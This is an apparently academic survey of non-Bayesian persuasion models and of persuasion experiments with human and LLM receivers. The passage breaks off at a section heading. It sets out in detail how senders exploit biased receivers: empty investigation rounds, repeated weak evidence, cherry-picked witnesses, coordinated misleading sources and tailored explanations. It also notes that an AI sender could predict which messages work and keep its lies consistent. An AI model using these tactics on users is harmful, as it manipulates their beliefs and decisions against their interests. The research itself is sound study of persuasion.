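The reason is easiest to see in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each item of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by this ratio. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition:

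log odds after n items = prior log odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

Each ratio is conditional on the earlier items. The total depends only on the whole set of items, not on their order or grouping. A copy of an earlier item adds nothing if the sender would repeat himself whether or not the claim is true, because the copy then has a ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

If reordering, splitting or repeating messages changes what someone believes, either she does not update by Bayes' rule or she misunderstands where the messages come from. Economists have modelled both mistakes, and their models make different predictions about which tactics work.

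### Order and splitting

The most common model of imperfect updating is a rule that David Grether proposed in 1980. It puts a weight on each part of the sum:

new log odds = prior weight × old log odds + evidence weight × log likelihood ratio

A Bayesian has both weights equal to 1. A prior weight below 1 means she partly forgets or ignores her earlier beliefs, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

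A judge with a prior weight of 0.8 and an evidence weight of 1 starts with a 50% belief in guilt. She hears an item that favours guilt by 3 to 1 and goes to 75%. Then she hears one that favours innocence by 3 to 1. She shrinks her old log odds by a fifth before adding the new item, so she ends at 44.5%. In the opposite order, she ends at 55.5%. If both items arrive together, they cancel and she stays at 50%. The latest item counts most because she discounts everything before it.

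Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, asks when a sender can benefit from this. In the courtroom example, the judge starts with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty and convicts if it reaches 50%. If her prior weight is below 1, the prosecutor does better with two investigations than with one, whatever her evidence weight. His first investigation can be completely uninformative, because the judge still discounts her old belief, which drifts from 30% towards 50%. The second investigation then has to move her belief less to secure a conviction. The results below are for a prior weight of 0.8 and an evidence weight of 1.

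| Judge | Investigations | Convictions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Any number | 60% | 70% |
| Prior weight 0.8 | One | 66% | 64% |
| Prior weight 0.8 | Two, the first empty | 71% | 59% |
| Prior weight 0.8 | Ten, the first nine empty | 94% | 36% |

A judge who refused to listen and acquitted everyone would be right 70% of the time, so each extra round leaves the judge who listens worse off. As the number of uninformative rounds grows, the conviction rate approaches 100%. Kobayashi considers such extreme outcomes unnatural in some contexts and suggests limiting the number of rounds or choosing another rule. The weak point is the assumption that an investigation that finds nothing raises the judge's belief in guilt from 30% to 34%. One could instead assume that she discounts her old belief only when she has real evidence, but then a barely informative message would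 have nearly the same effect.

Kobayashi's main theorem concerns divisibility, a property Martin Cripps introduced in 2018. An updating rule is divisible if two pieces of evidence lead to the same belief whether they arrive together or one after the other. Under some technical conditions, the sender is indifferent between sending one message and two in every persuasion problem exactly when the receiver's rule is divisible. Grether's rule is divisible only if the prior weight is 1.

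The evidence weight therefore doesn't affect whether spreading evidence over time helps the persuader, though it matters a good deal for a single message. If the judge has a prior weight of 1 and an evidence weight of 2, she overreacts to all evidence, and the prosecutor wins 76% of cases. If her evidence weight is 1/2, he wins 43%. A second investigation doesn't help him in either case. A receiver is vulnerable to a drawn-out presentation when she discounts the past. If she only overreacts to each item, a long exchange leaves her no worse off than a short one with the same evidence.

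### Receivers who hold on to what they believed

Many people change their beliefs too little when they get new evidence. In the simplest model of this, conservative Bayesianism, the new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the one Bayes' rule would give.

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (De Clippel and Zhang, 2022) works out what a committed sender can achieve with one message when the receiver doesn't update by Bayes' rule. The method covers any updating rule under which the receiver's belief depends only on her prior and the correct Bayesian posterior. The analyst adjusts the sender's payoff function for the distortion in the receiver's belief, then finds its concave closure as in the Bayesian case.

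If the judge's new belief is the average of her old belief and the Bayesian one, the prosecutor can bring her to 50% only with evidence that would bring a Bayesian to 70%. He can produce such evidence in only 0.3/0.7 = 43% of cases, and the judge is right 87% of the time, compared with 70% if she were Bayesian. If she gave her old belief a weight of 5/7, he would have to prove guilt outright to convince her, and she would always be right. If she gave it more weight, he could never convince her.

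With one message, a sender who wants the same thing in every state never does better against a more conservative receiver, and in some problems, like this one, he does worse. Other senders can gain from conservatism. In de Clippel and Zhang's example, Abe gathers information for a manager who is deciding whether to launch a venture and whom to put in charge. Abe wants her confident enough to launch and choose him, but if she becomes very confident, she will choose his colleague Bob. When she is slightly conservative, he can tell her more without making her choose Bob, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30. De Clippel and Zhang also prove that, within a broad class of rules that includes Bayes' rule, no rule makes a receiver easier to persuade than another in every problem. Bounded rationality therefore does not in general make people easier to persuade with one message.

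Conservatism protects the judge less well when the prosecutor can order further investigations. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) assumes that the receiver applies her bias after every message and takes the resulting belief as her next prior. A judge who gives equal weight to her prior and the Bayesian posterior then never rules anything out. Conclusive proof of innocence lowers her belief in guilt from 30% to only 15%. The prosecutor, who now knows that the defendant is innocent, can order a second investigation that flags every guilty defendant and 3.1% of innocent ones. If the result is "guilty", a Bayesian would move from 15% to 85%. This judge moves half as far, to 50%, and convicts. The second investigation raises the prosecutor's conviction rate from 42.9% to 44.6%, and he can order more if it fails.

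The prosecutor can gain only a limited amount from a conservative judge. Azrieli and Das point out that a conservative receiver's belief in a false claim, like a Bayesian's, doesn't rise on average. When the defendant is innocent, the judge's belief in guilt therefore averages at most 30%, so it can reach 50% in at most 60% of those cases. This caps convictions at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, however many investigations the prosecutor runs. The 60% limit doesn't apply to the judge with base-rate neglect, who convicts 91% of innocent defendants after ten rounds. If an experiment finds that people's belief in a falsehood rises on average, conservatism alone can't explain it.

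The sender also gains by repeating only the news he likes. For example, a seller wants to maximize a buyer's belief that his product is good. She starts at 50% and gives equal weight to her old belief and the new evidence. If he proves the truth once, her belief moves to 25% or 75%, and the average is still 50%. If he stops after bad news but repeats good news, the 75% rises to 87.5% and then approaches 100%, so the average rises towards 62.5%. Azrieli and Das found a plan that reaches 63.5% and showed that no plan can exceed 75%, but they did not find the best one. The usual graph no longer works, because message sequences that lead the seller to the same belief can lead the buyer to different ones, so the problem is much harder to analyze even with two states and a very simple bias.

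Repetition can also help the receiver. Imagine a patient who gives her old belief a weight of 0.8 and will agree to an operation only if she is at least two thirds sure she needs it. She starts at 50%. A test proves that she does need it, but this only brings her to 60%, so she refuses. If the doctor goes through the proof again, she reaches 68% and agrees.

The order of evidence matters much less for the conservative judge than under base-rate neglect. If she starts at 50% and gives equal weight to her old belief and the Bayesian posterior, the same two conflicting 3-to-1 items leave her at 49.1% or 50.9%, depending on their order.

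### Repetition and selection

Correlation neglect means treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Suppose the judge, still at 30%, hears a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her odds rise from 3/7 to 9/14, or a probability of 39%. If she hears it again and counts it as new, her probability rises to 49%. If she does the same a third time, she reaches 59% and convicts.

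A prosecutor who expects the receiver to count repeated reports as independent evidence can use a weaker report and repeat it more often. He wins 60% of cases with one copy, 76% with two, 83% with three and 94% with ten. With ten copies, each needs a likelihood ratio of only about 1.09. As de Clippel and Zhang note, a receiver who counts K copies as independent behaves like one with an evidence weight of K. The effect therefore depends on how many copies the receiver sees, not on when they arrive.

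*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) proves that a sender with enough signals can lead a receiver who treats them as independent to almost any belief in any state. Sending copies of one signal is enough if he wants her to hold the same belief whatever the truth is. To make her believe the opposite of the truth, he has to make the signals partly disagree with one another.

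Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a sender who wants the receiver to be at least two thirds sure of the wrong answer to a question, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true. He can achieve this one third of the time with a single signal, and always less than half of the time with copies of one signal. He can instead use three sources that are each right two thirds of the time. When the truth is "yes", all three say "yes" half the time, and two say "no" and one says "yes" the other half. When the truth is "no", he reverses the pattern. The receiver knows how accurate each source is, so she goes with the majority, and she is wrong half the time. Anyone who knew how he had coordinated the three sources could work out the truth every time. With ten sources that are each right 60% of the time, he can mislead her two thirds of the time.

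Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case because the receiver suspects no correlation and the sender can send as many signals as he likes. Repetition may also fail to persuade the receiver De Clippel and Zhang describe, who reads a report section by section, works out what each section alone would imply, and averages the results. Three copies of the item leave her at 39%, the same as one. Adding an irrelevant section lowers the average to 35%, though it would not change a Bayesian's belief.

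A sender can exploit people even with genuine, independent evidence by selecting which evidence to present. Suppose a witness supports the prosecution with probability 0.6 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 if not, again a ratio of 1.5. The prosecutor interviews ten witnesses and calls three who support him, if he can find three. A naive receiver assumes the three were chosen impartially and raises her probability of guilt from 30% to 59%. An informed receiver allows for biased selection, so she considers how likely it was that at least three of the ten would support him. That probability is 99% if the defendant is guilty and 83% if not, so she raises her probability of guilt only to 34%.

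The naive receiver ends at 59%, the same as the judge who heard one item three times. That judge needs to be warned that the items have a common source, while the naive receiver needs to be warned that the prosecutor interviewed seven more people. Even an informed receiver can't do the calculation without the number of interviews, and in a conversation she rarely knows how many arguments the sender considered and dropped.

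### Misreading motives

Level-k models describe how many steps of strategic reasoning people take. In one version, a level-0 adviser tells the truth, a level-1 client believes him, a level-2 adviser exploits her belief, a level-3 client corrects for that, and so on. In 2003, Vincent Crawford applied this kind of reasoning to lying.

The financial adviser in the earlier example wants his client to invest 0.1 more than she should. If she believes him, he adds 0.1 to the right number and gets his way. If she expects this, she subtracts 0.1 and learns the right number. If he expects her to subtract, he adds 0.2 and gets his way again. Who gains depends on who reasons one step further than the other, which has to be measured because the model doesn't specify it.

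Naive trust does less harm than one might expect when interests nearly coincide, but it can do a lot of harm when they don't. At a bias of 0.1, the client who believes an exaggerating adviser has a squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.031 in the best single-message equilibrium between fully rational players. At a bias of 0.3, her error is 0.09, slightly worse than the 0.083 she would get by ignoring him. A judge who believes a prosecutor's unsupported word convicts all 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty.

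### What noise costs the sender

The mistakes so far lean in a predictable direction. In quantal response models, the receiver's beliefs are correct but her decision is noisy, and she makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. For the judge the standard formula is

P(convict) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ × (u_acquit − u_convict)))

where u_acquit and u_convict are the payoffs she expects from each decision, and λ measures how reliably she picks the better one. At λ = 0 she tosses a coin, and as λ grows she approaches perfect choice.

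The prosecutor's best plan against a perfectly rational judge leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting after a "guilty" report. A noisy judge in that position convicts only half the time. If she earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is 10, his conviction rate falls from 60% to 30%, the same rate he would get from an investigation that fully revealed the truth. He does better with a more accurate investigation than his original one, in which a "guilty" report raises her belief in guilt to about 62%. It flags 48% of defendants, and she convicts 92% of those, so he wins 44% of cases. Because he has to give the noisy judge better evidence, she is right 81% of the time, compared with 70% for a perfectly rational judge under the original plan.

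Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, prove general results for a receiver with two possible actions. For example, a seller's product may have any of several quality grades. He can lump the better grades together as "recommended" and reveal each of the poorer grades exactly, a scheme that Feng and colleagues call censorship. Or he can lump the poorer grades together too, as "not recommended". A perfectly rational buyer never buys the poorer grades, so the seller does equally well either way. A noisy buyer sometimes buys them by mistake, and does so disproportionately often when the grade is only just too low, so the seller gains by revealing the exact grade.

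If the seller cares only about the sale, censorship is optimal at every level of noise, and he should reveal more the noisier the buyer is. Even without knowing how noisy she is, he can always earn at least half of what the best scheme would earn by using the censorship scheme designed for a perfectly rational buyer. In the courtroom example, that scheme earned 30%, compared with 44% for the best scheme.

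However, censorship may give the sender only a small fraction of the best payoff if the sender's payoff also depends on the state, as it does for a video platform that earns more from some clips than from others. This fraction shrinks as the number of states grows. Feng and colleagues also show that no scheme can guarantee any fixed share of the best payoff to a sender who knows nothing about the receiver's noise.

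De Clippel and Zhang consider a more cautious sender, who wants a result that holds for any small error in the receiver's belief. If the judge's posterior could be off by up to 5 percentage points, the prosecutor should aim for 55%, which guarantees him convictions in 0.3/0.55 = 54.5% of cases. That is only 5.5 points below the 60% he would get by aiming for exactly 50% if the judge made no errors. If the judge does make errors, aiming for 50% could lose him every conviction.

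### Limited memory on either side

Somebody who can't remember a long exchange has to rely on a summary of it. A receiver might, for example, keep a tally with three positions: leaning towards innocence, neutral and leaning towards guilt. She starts at neutral, and each item of evidence moves her one step towards the side it supports, if there is room to move. Two items for guilt followed by one for innocence leave her at neutral, because the second item for guilt couldn't move her any further. If the item for innocence comes first, she ends up leaning towards guilt. The sender therefore gains by saving strong evidence for when the tally has room to move.

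Andrea Wilson asked in a 2014 paper how a person who will see a long series of signals should best use such a small memory. Under the best rule, somebody who has reached an extreme position mostly ignores further evidence. This looks like confirmation bias from the outside, and it gives early evidence a lasting advantage. But the signals in Wilson's model come from nature, not from a sender who chooses them.

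A second round can protect the receiver if the liar forgets. *Communication with forgetful liars* (Jehiel, 2021) models a suspect who has to tell his story twice. He remembers what he said the first time if it was true, but if he lied, he forgets it and knows only which lies suspects in general tell. If his two stories are inconsistent, the investigator assumes the worst.

Suppose that a suspect's degree of innocence is 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, with equal probability, and that he wants the investigator's estimate of it to be as high as possible. With perfect memory, cheap talk conveys nothing. If liars are forgetful, there is an equilibrium in which every liar claims complete innocence, because a forgetful person can only be sure of repeating a lie that everyone tells. The 13 guiltiest types, from 0 to 0.12, make this claim, and so does the suspect who really is completely innocent.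 The investigator's estimate for all of them is their average, about 0.127. A suspect at 0.13 or above would only lower her estimate by lying, so he tells the truth, and she learns the exact degree of innocence for 87 of the 101 types. The completely innocent suspect suffers most, since he tells the truth and her estimate for him is still 0.127.

Jehiel shows that as the possible degrees of innocence become finer, every equilibrium without randomisation comes close to revealing the full truth. In these equilibria the investigator never catches anyone in a contradiction, because the fear of being caught is enough to deter lies that would risk one. The result can fail if a liar knows from experience how he lies in each situation, because he can then reconstruct his story, and some equilibria are far from revealing the truth. A chatbot usually has access to the whole transcript, so repeated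 questioning puts less pressure on it to tell the truth than on a human liar, and its user is more likely to be the one who forgets.

### Persuasion by interpretation

A sender may offer an explanation of the evidence without changing the evidence itself. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam assume that both sides have already seen the facts. The sender proposes an explanation of how the facts came about, and the receiver adopts it if it makes the facts at least as probable as her own explanation did.

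In the courtroom, suppose the prosecutor says the evidence was certain to appear if the defendant was guilty and had a 3/7 chance of appearing if he was innocent. The evidence then had an overall probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60%, and the judge's posterior belief in guilt is 50%. So the prosecutor can win a conviction if the evidence had a probability of 60% or less under the judge's own explanation. To raise her posterior to 90%, he needs a story under which the evidence had a probability of 1/3. He can make her certain of guilt if the evidence had a probability of 30% or less under her own explanation.

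When the record is long, the sender can more easily find a story that fits it better than a competing explanation does. Suppose the evidence consists of ten details, each with two equally likely outcomes if they are due to chance. Chance then gives the exact combination a probability of 1 in 1,024, and almost any story tailored to those details will fit better. The receiver's mistake is to judge a story only by its fit, without asking how many other stories the sender could have told if the facts had been different. A rule that penalized tailored stories would make the tactic less effective, as would requiring the sender to state his story before the facts come in.

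In *Strategic Interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen let the sender influence how the receiver understands messages. De Clippel and Zhang say that the sender in this model supplies the dictionary the receiver uses to read his messages, and note that this sometimes lets him persuade the receiver completely.

### From one message to several

Of these models, only those of Kobayashi, Azrieli and Das, and Jehiel have both a sender who plans and messages that arrive one after another. Wilson's model has a long series of signals, but nobody designs them. The receiver with correlation neglect may get many signals, but she could just as well get them all at once. Quantal response, de Clippel and Zhang's rules, level-k reasoning in its simplest form, and persuasion by interpretation describe a single step. Extending them to several steps requires further assumptions, which can determine the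 result.

Azrieli and Das show that the effect of even a simple bias depends on how it is applied across messages. Suppose a buyer starts at 50%, averages her old belief with the correct new one, and sees the same conclusive proof twice. If she applies the bias after each message and treats the result as her new starting point, she moves to 75% and then to 87.5%. If she updates correctly throughout and applies the bias once at the end, she reaches 75% regardless of the number of messages. If she applies the bias after each message but always averages with her original 50%, she also stays at 75%. A one-message experiment cannot distinguish these three cases. Azrieli and Das prefer the first assumption, though they cite an experiment by Sarnoff in which, for many participants, the latest belief did not contain everything that shaped the next one.

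Extending quantal response to several rounds raises a similar question, which is whether the judge errs only in her final decision or afresh each time the sender asks. If she errs only in her final decision, the argument that a committed sender can collapse a conversation into one message still holds, and extra rounds gain him nothing. If she makes a fresh error each time and a "yes" is final, he can gain by asking repeatedly. At a belief of 40% and λ = 10, she agrees with probability 12% each time, so if he asks ten times, she agrees at least once with probability 72%. Noise reduced his convictions before, but here it increases them, even though he has given her no evidence. With level-k reasoning, extra rounds can instead help the receiver, because a client who compares an adviser's early claims with what later happened can work out how far he exaggerates.

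In all of these models the receiver says nothing until she acts. The sender knows her rule, so he can calculate her belief after each message without asking. A real sender doesn't know whether a person counts repeated evidence twice or averages it, which affects the tactic he should use, but he can learn this from her replies. Suppose he gives the judge the same item twice. If she then says she is 49% sure, she is counting it twice and he should repeat it, but if she says 39%, she is averaging and he needs a better item.

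## Laboratory persuasion games with human receivers

The receivers in the previous sections follow rules that theorists chose. Experimenters can test whether people follow such rules by running small games in which the experimenter knows the true state, pays participants according to their choices and records every message.

### One-message games

The best-known test of cheap talk is an experiment that Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang published in 2006. The sender sees a number and sends a message about it, and the receiver then picks a number. The receiver earns most if her choice matches the true number, while the sender earns most if her choice is higher than the true number by a fixed amount, called the bias. Cai and Wang varied the bias and found that messages carried less information when the bias was larger, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. Overall, though, senders revealed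 more, and receivers relied on the messages more, than they would in the most informative equilibrium. Economists call this over-communication, and level-k reasoning is one explanation for it.

Over-communication can help the receiver. With a bias of 0.3, the financial adviser in the earlier example conveys nothing in equilibrium, so his client gains from any truth he reveals. She loses only if she trusts him more than his honesty warrants. People also trust human senders too much, so an experiment with an AI sender needs a human sender for comparison before researchers can attribute the excess trust to the AI.

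Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego tested the effect of commitment in an experiment published in 2022. The sender chose a plan for his messages, then learned the state and could revise the plan. The experimenters varied how committed he was by changing the probability that the original plan would count. In some sessions he could lie, and in others he could only tell the truth or stay silent.

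In the courtroom example, the theory predicts that commitment makes the prosecutor's messages more informative if he can lie, and less informative if he can only prove the truth or stay silent. If he can lie, he conveys nothing without commitment and wins 60% of cases with it. If he can only prove the truth or stay silent, the judge learns everything without commitment. With commitment, he can promise to stay silent about every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts whenever the prosecutor is silent, which is again 60% of cases.

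Participants moved in the predicted direction both when senders could lie and when they couldn't. But some senders behaved as if their plans did not bind them, revealing too much when they couldn't lie and too little when they could. In theory, a fully committed sender conveys the same information under both rules, but in the experiment receivers learned more when lying was impossible. A ban on false statements may therefore protect people even where it should make no difference in theory.

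### A repeated game with real language

The messages in these experiments are numbers or colours. Apel, Erev and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, replaced them with hotel reviews that guests had written on Booking.com. A sender, whom they call the expert, plays ten rounds with the same receiver, each about a different hotel:

1. The expert sees seven reviews of the hotel, with the score out of ten that each guest gave.
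2. He sends the receiver one review without its score.
3. She accepts the hotel or stays at home.
4. A computer draws one of the seven scores at random. If she accepted, she earns that score minus 8 points, and if she stayed at home, she earns nothing. He earns one point whenever she accepts.
5. Both see her choice, the drawn score and their payoffs.

The expert must choose from genuine reviews, but he can pick an unrepresentative one. The receiver therefore faces the problem of selected evidence described in the previous section, and she has ten rounds to learn how he chooses reviews.

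Apel and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them $2.50 each, plus a possible $1 bonus that became more likely with every point. Their main dataset has 408 pairs, and a second one has 101 pairs who saw ten other hotels. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check and any receiver who could not recognise the reviews they had read. Only 816 of the 3,548 people who started the main experiment remained, so the results come from unusually attentive readers.

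Receivers accepted 7.18 hotels out of ten on average. Six of the ten hotels had an average score above 8, so a receiver who knew all the scores would have accepted those six. Apel and colleagues also computed an equilibrium in which the receiver accepts nine. In this equilibrium, the expert sends a review with a score above 8 for each of the nine hotels that have one, and the receiver accepts each time because these nine hotels average slightly more than 8. The expert mixes three poor hotels with six good ones, much as the committed prosecutor mixes innocent defendants with guilty ones.

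Apel and colleagues had to simplify the game to get this prediction. In their model, the players settle all ten hotels at once, nobody reacts to earlier rounds, and the messages are scores. They write that no results on the existence of equilibria are available for the full repeated game. So even ten rounds with one fixed message each are harder to analyze than the one-message problem.

The acceptance rate is also weak evidence of persuasion. The ten hotels averaged 8.01, so a receiver who ignored every review and accepted everything would have broken even. Receivers accepted more often when the review they read had a higher hidden score, which is more informative, since they could evidently judge quality from the text.

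### Words compared with numbers

Apel and colleagues also ran the game with another 60 pairs, but these experts saw only scores and sent one of them. Three poor hotels had some scores above 8, and two of these hotels averaged less than 7.97. For those two, experts sent a score above 8 less often than experts in the original game sent a review with such a score. Receivers who saw a score below 8 accepted more often than receivers who read a review with a hidden score below 8. Both experts and receivers came closer to the computed equilibrium with reviews than with scores.

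This does not show that language makes people more rational in general. The difference between the experts comes from two hotels. A player can also depart from this equilibrium without making a mistake, because the model leaves out reputation, which the real game allows for.

In another version, receivers who saw both the review and its score were less likely to accept when the score was between 7 and 8 than receivers who saw only the text. Apel and colleagues suggest that words are vaguer than numbers, so readers may mistake a lukewarm review for a better one. If so, an expert benefits from sending only the text when the hotel falls just short.

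### What changed over ten rounds

Experts exaggerated more as the game went on. Apel and colleagues took the range from the score nearest the hotel's average to the highest score available, and measured how far along it the chosen review's score lay. If the range runs from 8 to 10, an expert who sends a review with a score of 9 has exaggerated by one half. Experts also exaggerated by a larger fraction when the range was wider.

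Receivers accepted slightly less often in later rounds. They may have trusted the expert less or become better at reading reviews, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Receivers were less likely to accept after a higher score in the previous round. If good results had built trust in the expert, they should have been more likely to accept. Apel and colleagues suggest that people who had accepted and lost wanted to win back their losses. The feedback also makes it hard to detect an exaggerating expert, because a low score after a glowing review may mean that the expert picked an unrepresentative review, or only that the computer happened to draw a low score.

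### People against fixed artificial experts

When both players are human, an experimenter cannot tell whether a receiver has changed or is responding to a change in the expert. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* by replacing the expert with simple programs whose rules never changed. They released the game as a phone app with 1,068 hotels. A hotel was good if its seven scores averaged at least 8, and about half were. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hotel or declining a bad one, so she knew after every round whether the hotel was good.

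*Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same game, sorts the experts into three types. A naive expert, not to be confused with a naive receiver, ignores the hotel's quality and past rounds. A stationary expert considers only the quality, and an adaptive expert takes past rounds into account. The table gives an example of each type and shows how much a receiver can learn from the same favourable review in each case.

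| Type | Example | Chance that the hotel is good after a favourable review |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The greedy expert always sends the review with the highest score. | 50% |
| Stationary | The honest expert sends the highest-scored review of a good hotel and the lowest-scored review of a bad one. | 100% |
| Adaptive | The backward-looking expert sends the highest-scored review if the player accepted last time, and otherwise the one nearest the average. | 50% if she accepted last time, 100% if she declined |

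These percentages hold when each review is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and a hotel counts as good if at least four of its seven reviews are favourable. The greedy expert can then find a favourable review for 127 hotels out of 128, so the player learns almost nothing from his choice. Real reviews come in many grades, so even a greedy expert's choice is somewhat informative. But the player still has to work out which expert she is facing, which she can do only by comparing his reviews with what she later learns about the hotels.

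Each player met six of the twelve experts. She played ten-round games against one expert until she reached a target of 8 to 10 points, then moved on to the next. Shapira and colleagues collected 87,204 decisions from the 245 people who beat all six of their experts. Players accepted 58% of the hotels. The rewards were for finishing, so the incentive for any single decision was indirect. Some players could enter a $100 lottery, and students on one course, who made up at least half of the sample, earned extra credit.

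Shapira and colleagues report that players learned, citing a rise in their share of correct decisions as they approached the game in which they beat an expert. Part of this rise is automatic, because the final game is by definition one in which the player reached the target, after missing it in every earlier game. A comparison with guessing is more convincing. Someone who tossed a coin each round would get at least 8 points in only 5.5% of games and so would need about 110 games on average to beat six experts, while the median player needed 37. This comparison overstates the skill of people in general, since the data exclude those who gave up.

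The greedy expert won more acceptances than any of the other five in his group, although players met him repeatedly and could learn his rule. Reputation did not make honesty the sender's best strategy in this game, perhaps partly because a player could not switch experts and had to keep playing the same one until she beat him. Shapira and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Maya Raifer and others in which greedy selection worked well against people in a similar game.

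### How predictable the choices are

An AI sender that can predict how someone will respond to each message can pick the most effective one. These datasets differ in how much such a sender could learn from earlier rounds.

Apel and colleagues trained several machine-learning models to predict whether receivers would accept hotels that the models had not seen in training. A model that always guessed "accept" was right 73.3% of the time. The most accurate model, which used only features of the reviews, was right 78.8% of the time. Adding the receiver's earlier choices and results lowered its accuracy to 76.9%, and made little difference or gave mixed results for other models. Strongly positive words and an explicit statement that the guest had nothing negative to report were among the most useful features of the text.

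In the phone game, history seems to have been more useful. Shapira and colleagues trained models on 210 players and tested them on 35 others who faced six different experts. A simple method that predicted each choice only from how earlier players had responded to the same review was right 77.4% of the time. A neural network that also processed the earlier rounds was right 82.6% of the time. The network differed from the simple method in other ways too, so history may not account for the whole gain.

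The feedback may explain the difference between the two studies. The app told players after each round whether the hotel was good, while Apel and colleagues' receivers saw only one random score. The artificial experts also followed fixed rules, which a player could discover and then act on consistently.

The network predicted players' choices almost as well when they faced experts absent from its training data. With training data from 34 players, it was right 81.8% of the time if those players had faced the same experts as the test players, and 80.2% if they had faced different ones. Much of what determines a player's choice therefore carries over from one expert to another. But the hardest 15% of cases remained close to unpredictable, and the network trained on human data was right in only 53.7% of them.

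### Language models as substitute players

Data from human players is slow and expensive to collect, so Shapira and colleagues (2024) asked whether LLMs could play the receiver and provide the training data instead. They had five models, including Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B and Meta's Llama-3, play against the same six experts as the human players. To vary the simulated players, they told each one to behave like a certain kind of person, such as an optimist or someone who cares about location. They trained a separate, smaller model on these games and tested it on 100 human players.

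Training on enough players simulated by Qwen gave better predictions than training on data from 110 people. Accuracy was 77.1% with 64 simulated players and 79.1% with 4,096. For comparison, Shapira and colleagues created players who ignored the past and accepted whenever an LLM's estimate of the review's score was high enough. Training on these players gave about 76.6% accuracy, so Qwen's more realistic play added two or three percentage points.

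The other models were less successful. With 1,024 simulated players, Google's Gemini 1.5 also did better than this comparison, but Google's Chat-Bison and both versions of Llama-3 did worse. Without any human data, a researcher would not have known which of the five models to trust. The prediction models trained on simulated players were also poorly calibrated, in that their predicted probabilities did not match how often people accepted. Training on a mixture of human and simulated players gave better calibration than training on either alone.

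Human data helped even more when it was used to train the LLM itself. Shapira and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3, which had produced the worst simulated players, on the games of 110 people. They then used it to generate new players, and a model trained on those players predicted human choices with 80.1% accuracy. Adding the original human games to the training data left the accuracy unchanged but reduced the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.08. The best results therefore came from using an LLM to extend a human dataset rather than replace it.

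The simulated players were most useful when they responded to the previous two rounds as people did. Predictions were worse when the players resembled people in how they responded to a review's tone, but with only five models, both patterns are tentative. Against the honest expert, however, players who ignored earlier rounds and judged only the current review provided the best training data, because a player who trusts him needs only to read what he sends.

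The same group's 2023 study, in the version published in 2025, used much simpler simulated players that followed a few rules of thumb and improved with practice. Training on simulated data alone gave 78.6% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for human data alone, but training on both gave a slightly higher 83.6%. The two studies are not directly comparable because the later study tested predictions against new experts and had more human data to train on.

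A later revision of the 2024 paper adds a second game, in which an LLM seller writes its own messages to a buyer over 20 rounds. Models trained on 1,024 games between LLMs predicted human buyers better than models trained on 72 games with people, as long as the models could use at least four earlier rounds. The human data consisted of only 90 games, so the result shows that many simulated games can be more useful for training than a very small human sample, but not that a simulated game is as good as a real one.

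### What the receiver cannot do

In the hotel games, unlike in many studies of persuasion, players have something to gain from a correct decision, the scores determine whether a hotel was good, and an expert who misleads a receiver has to face her again in the next round.

But the receiver can only accept or decline. She cannot tell the expert that she worries about noise, so the expert cannot look for a review that addresses it. She also cannot ask to see the lowest-scored review. That request would put pressure on an expert with a poor hotel, because refusing would suggest that the hotel is poor. Even in the game with an LLM seller, the buyer can only buy or not buy. These games therefore cannot measure how conversation might help either side.

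The games also need a right answer. A hotel with an average score of 7.9 is a bad choice under the rules, whatever the guest values. When someone asks a chatbot whether to support a tax or leave a job, the answer depends partly on what she cares about, and she can't check a score afterwards to find out whether the chatbot misled her.

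## Dialogues simulated with language models on both sides

An LLM in the receiver's role can object and ask questions, unlike the players in the hotel games, and researchers can run thousands of these conversations without recruiting anyone. But the results apply to people only if the simulated receiver responds to persuasion as people do.

Several studies build these simulations on Bayesian persuasion, a model in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal to a receiver, as a prosecutor might commit to an investigation before knowing its result. Each study had to represent the parts of this model in ordinary language. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses LLMs to search for the sender's best rule. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the sender explains its rule to the receiver during the conversation. *Towards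 Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) measures how far a sender shifts the receiver's opinion in one round and in three.

| Part of the model | Li and colleagues | He and colleagues | Cheng and You |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A written description, for example of a student | Whether a proposal will turn out well or badly | Whether a debatable claim is right |
| Prior | Fixed numbers | Numbers that an LLM chose to fit each scenario | The receiver's opinion before the exchange |
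| Receiver's action | For example, hire or don't hire | Accept or reject | A level of support from 1 to 7 |
| Commitment | The receiver's prompt contains the sender's rule | The sender describes how honest it is likely to be | None, but the receiver's prompt says that the sender uses information objectively |

### Writing the rule into the receiver's prompt

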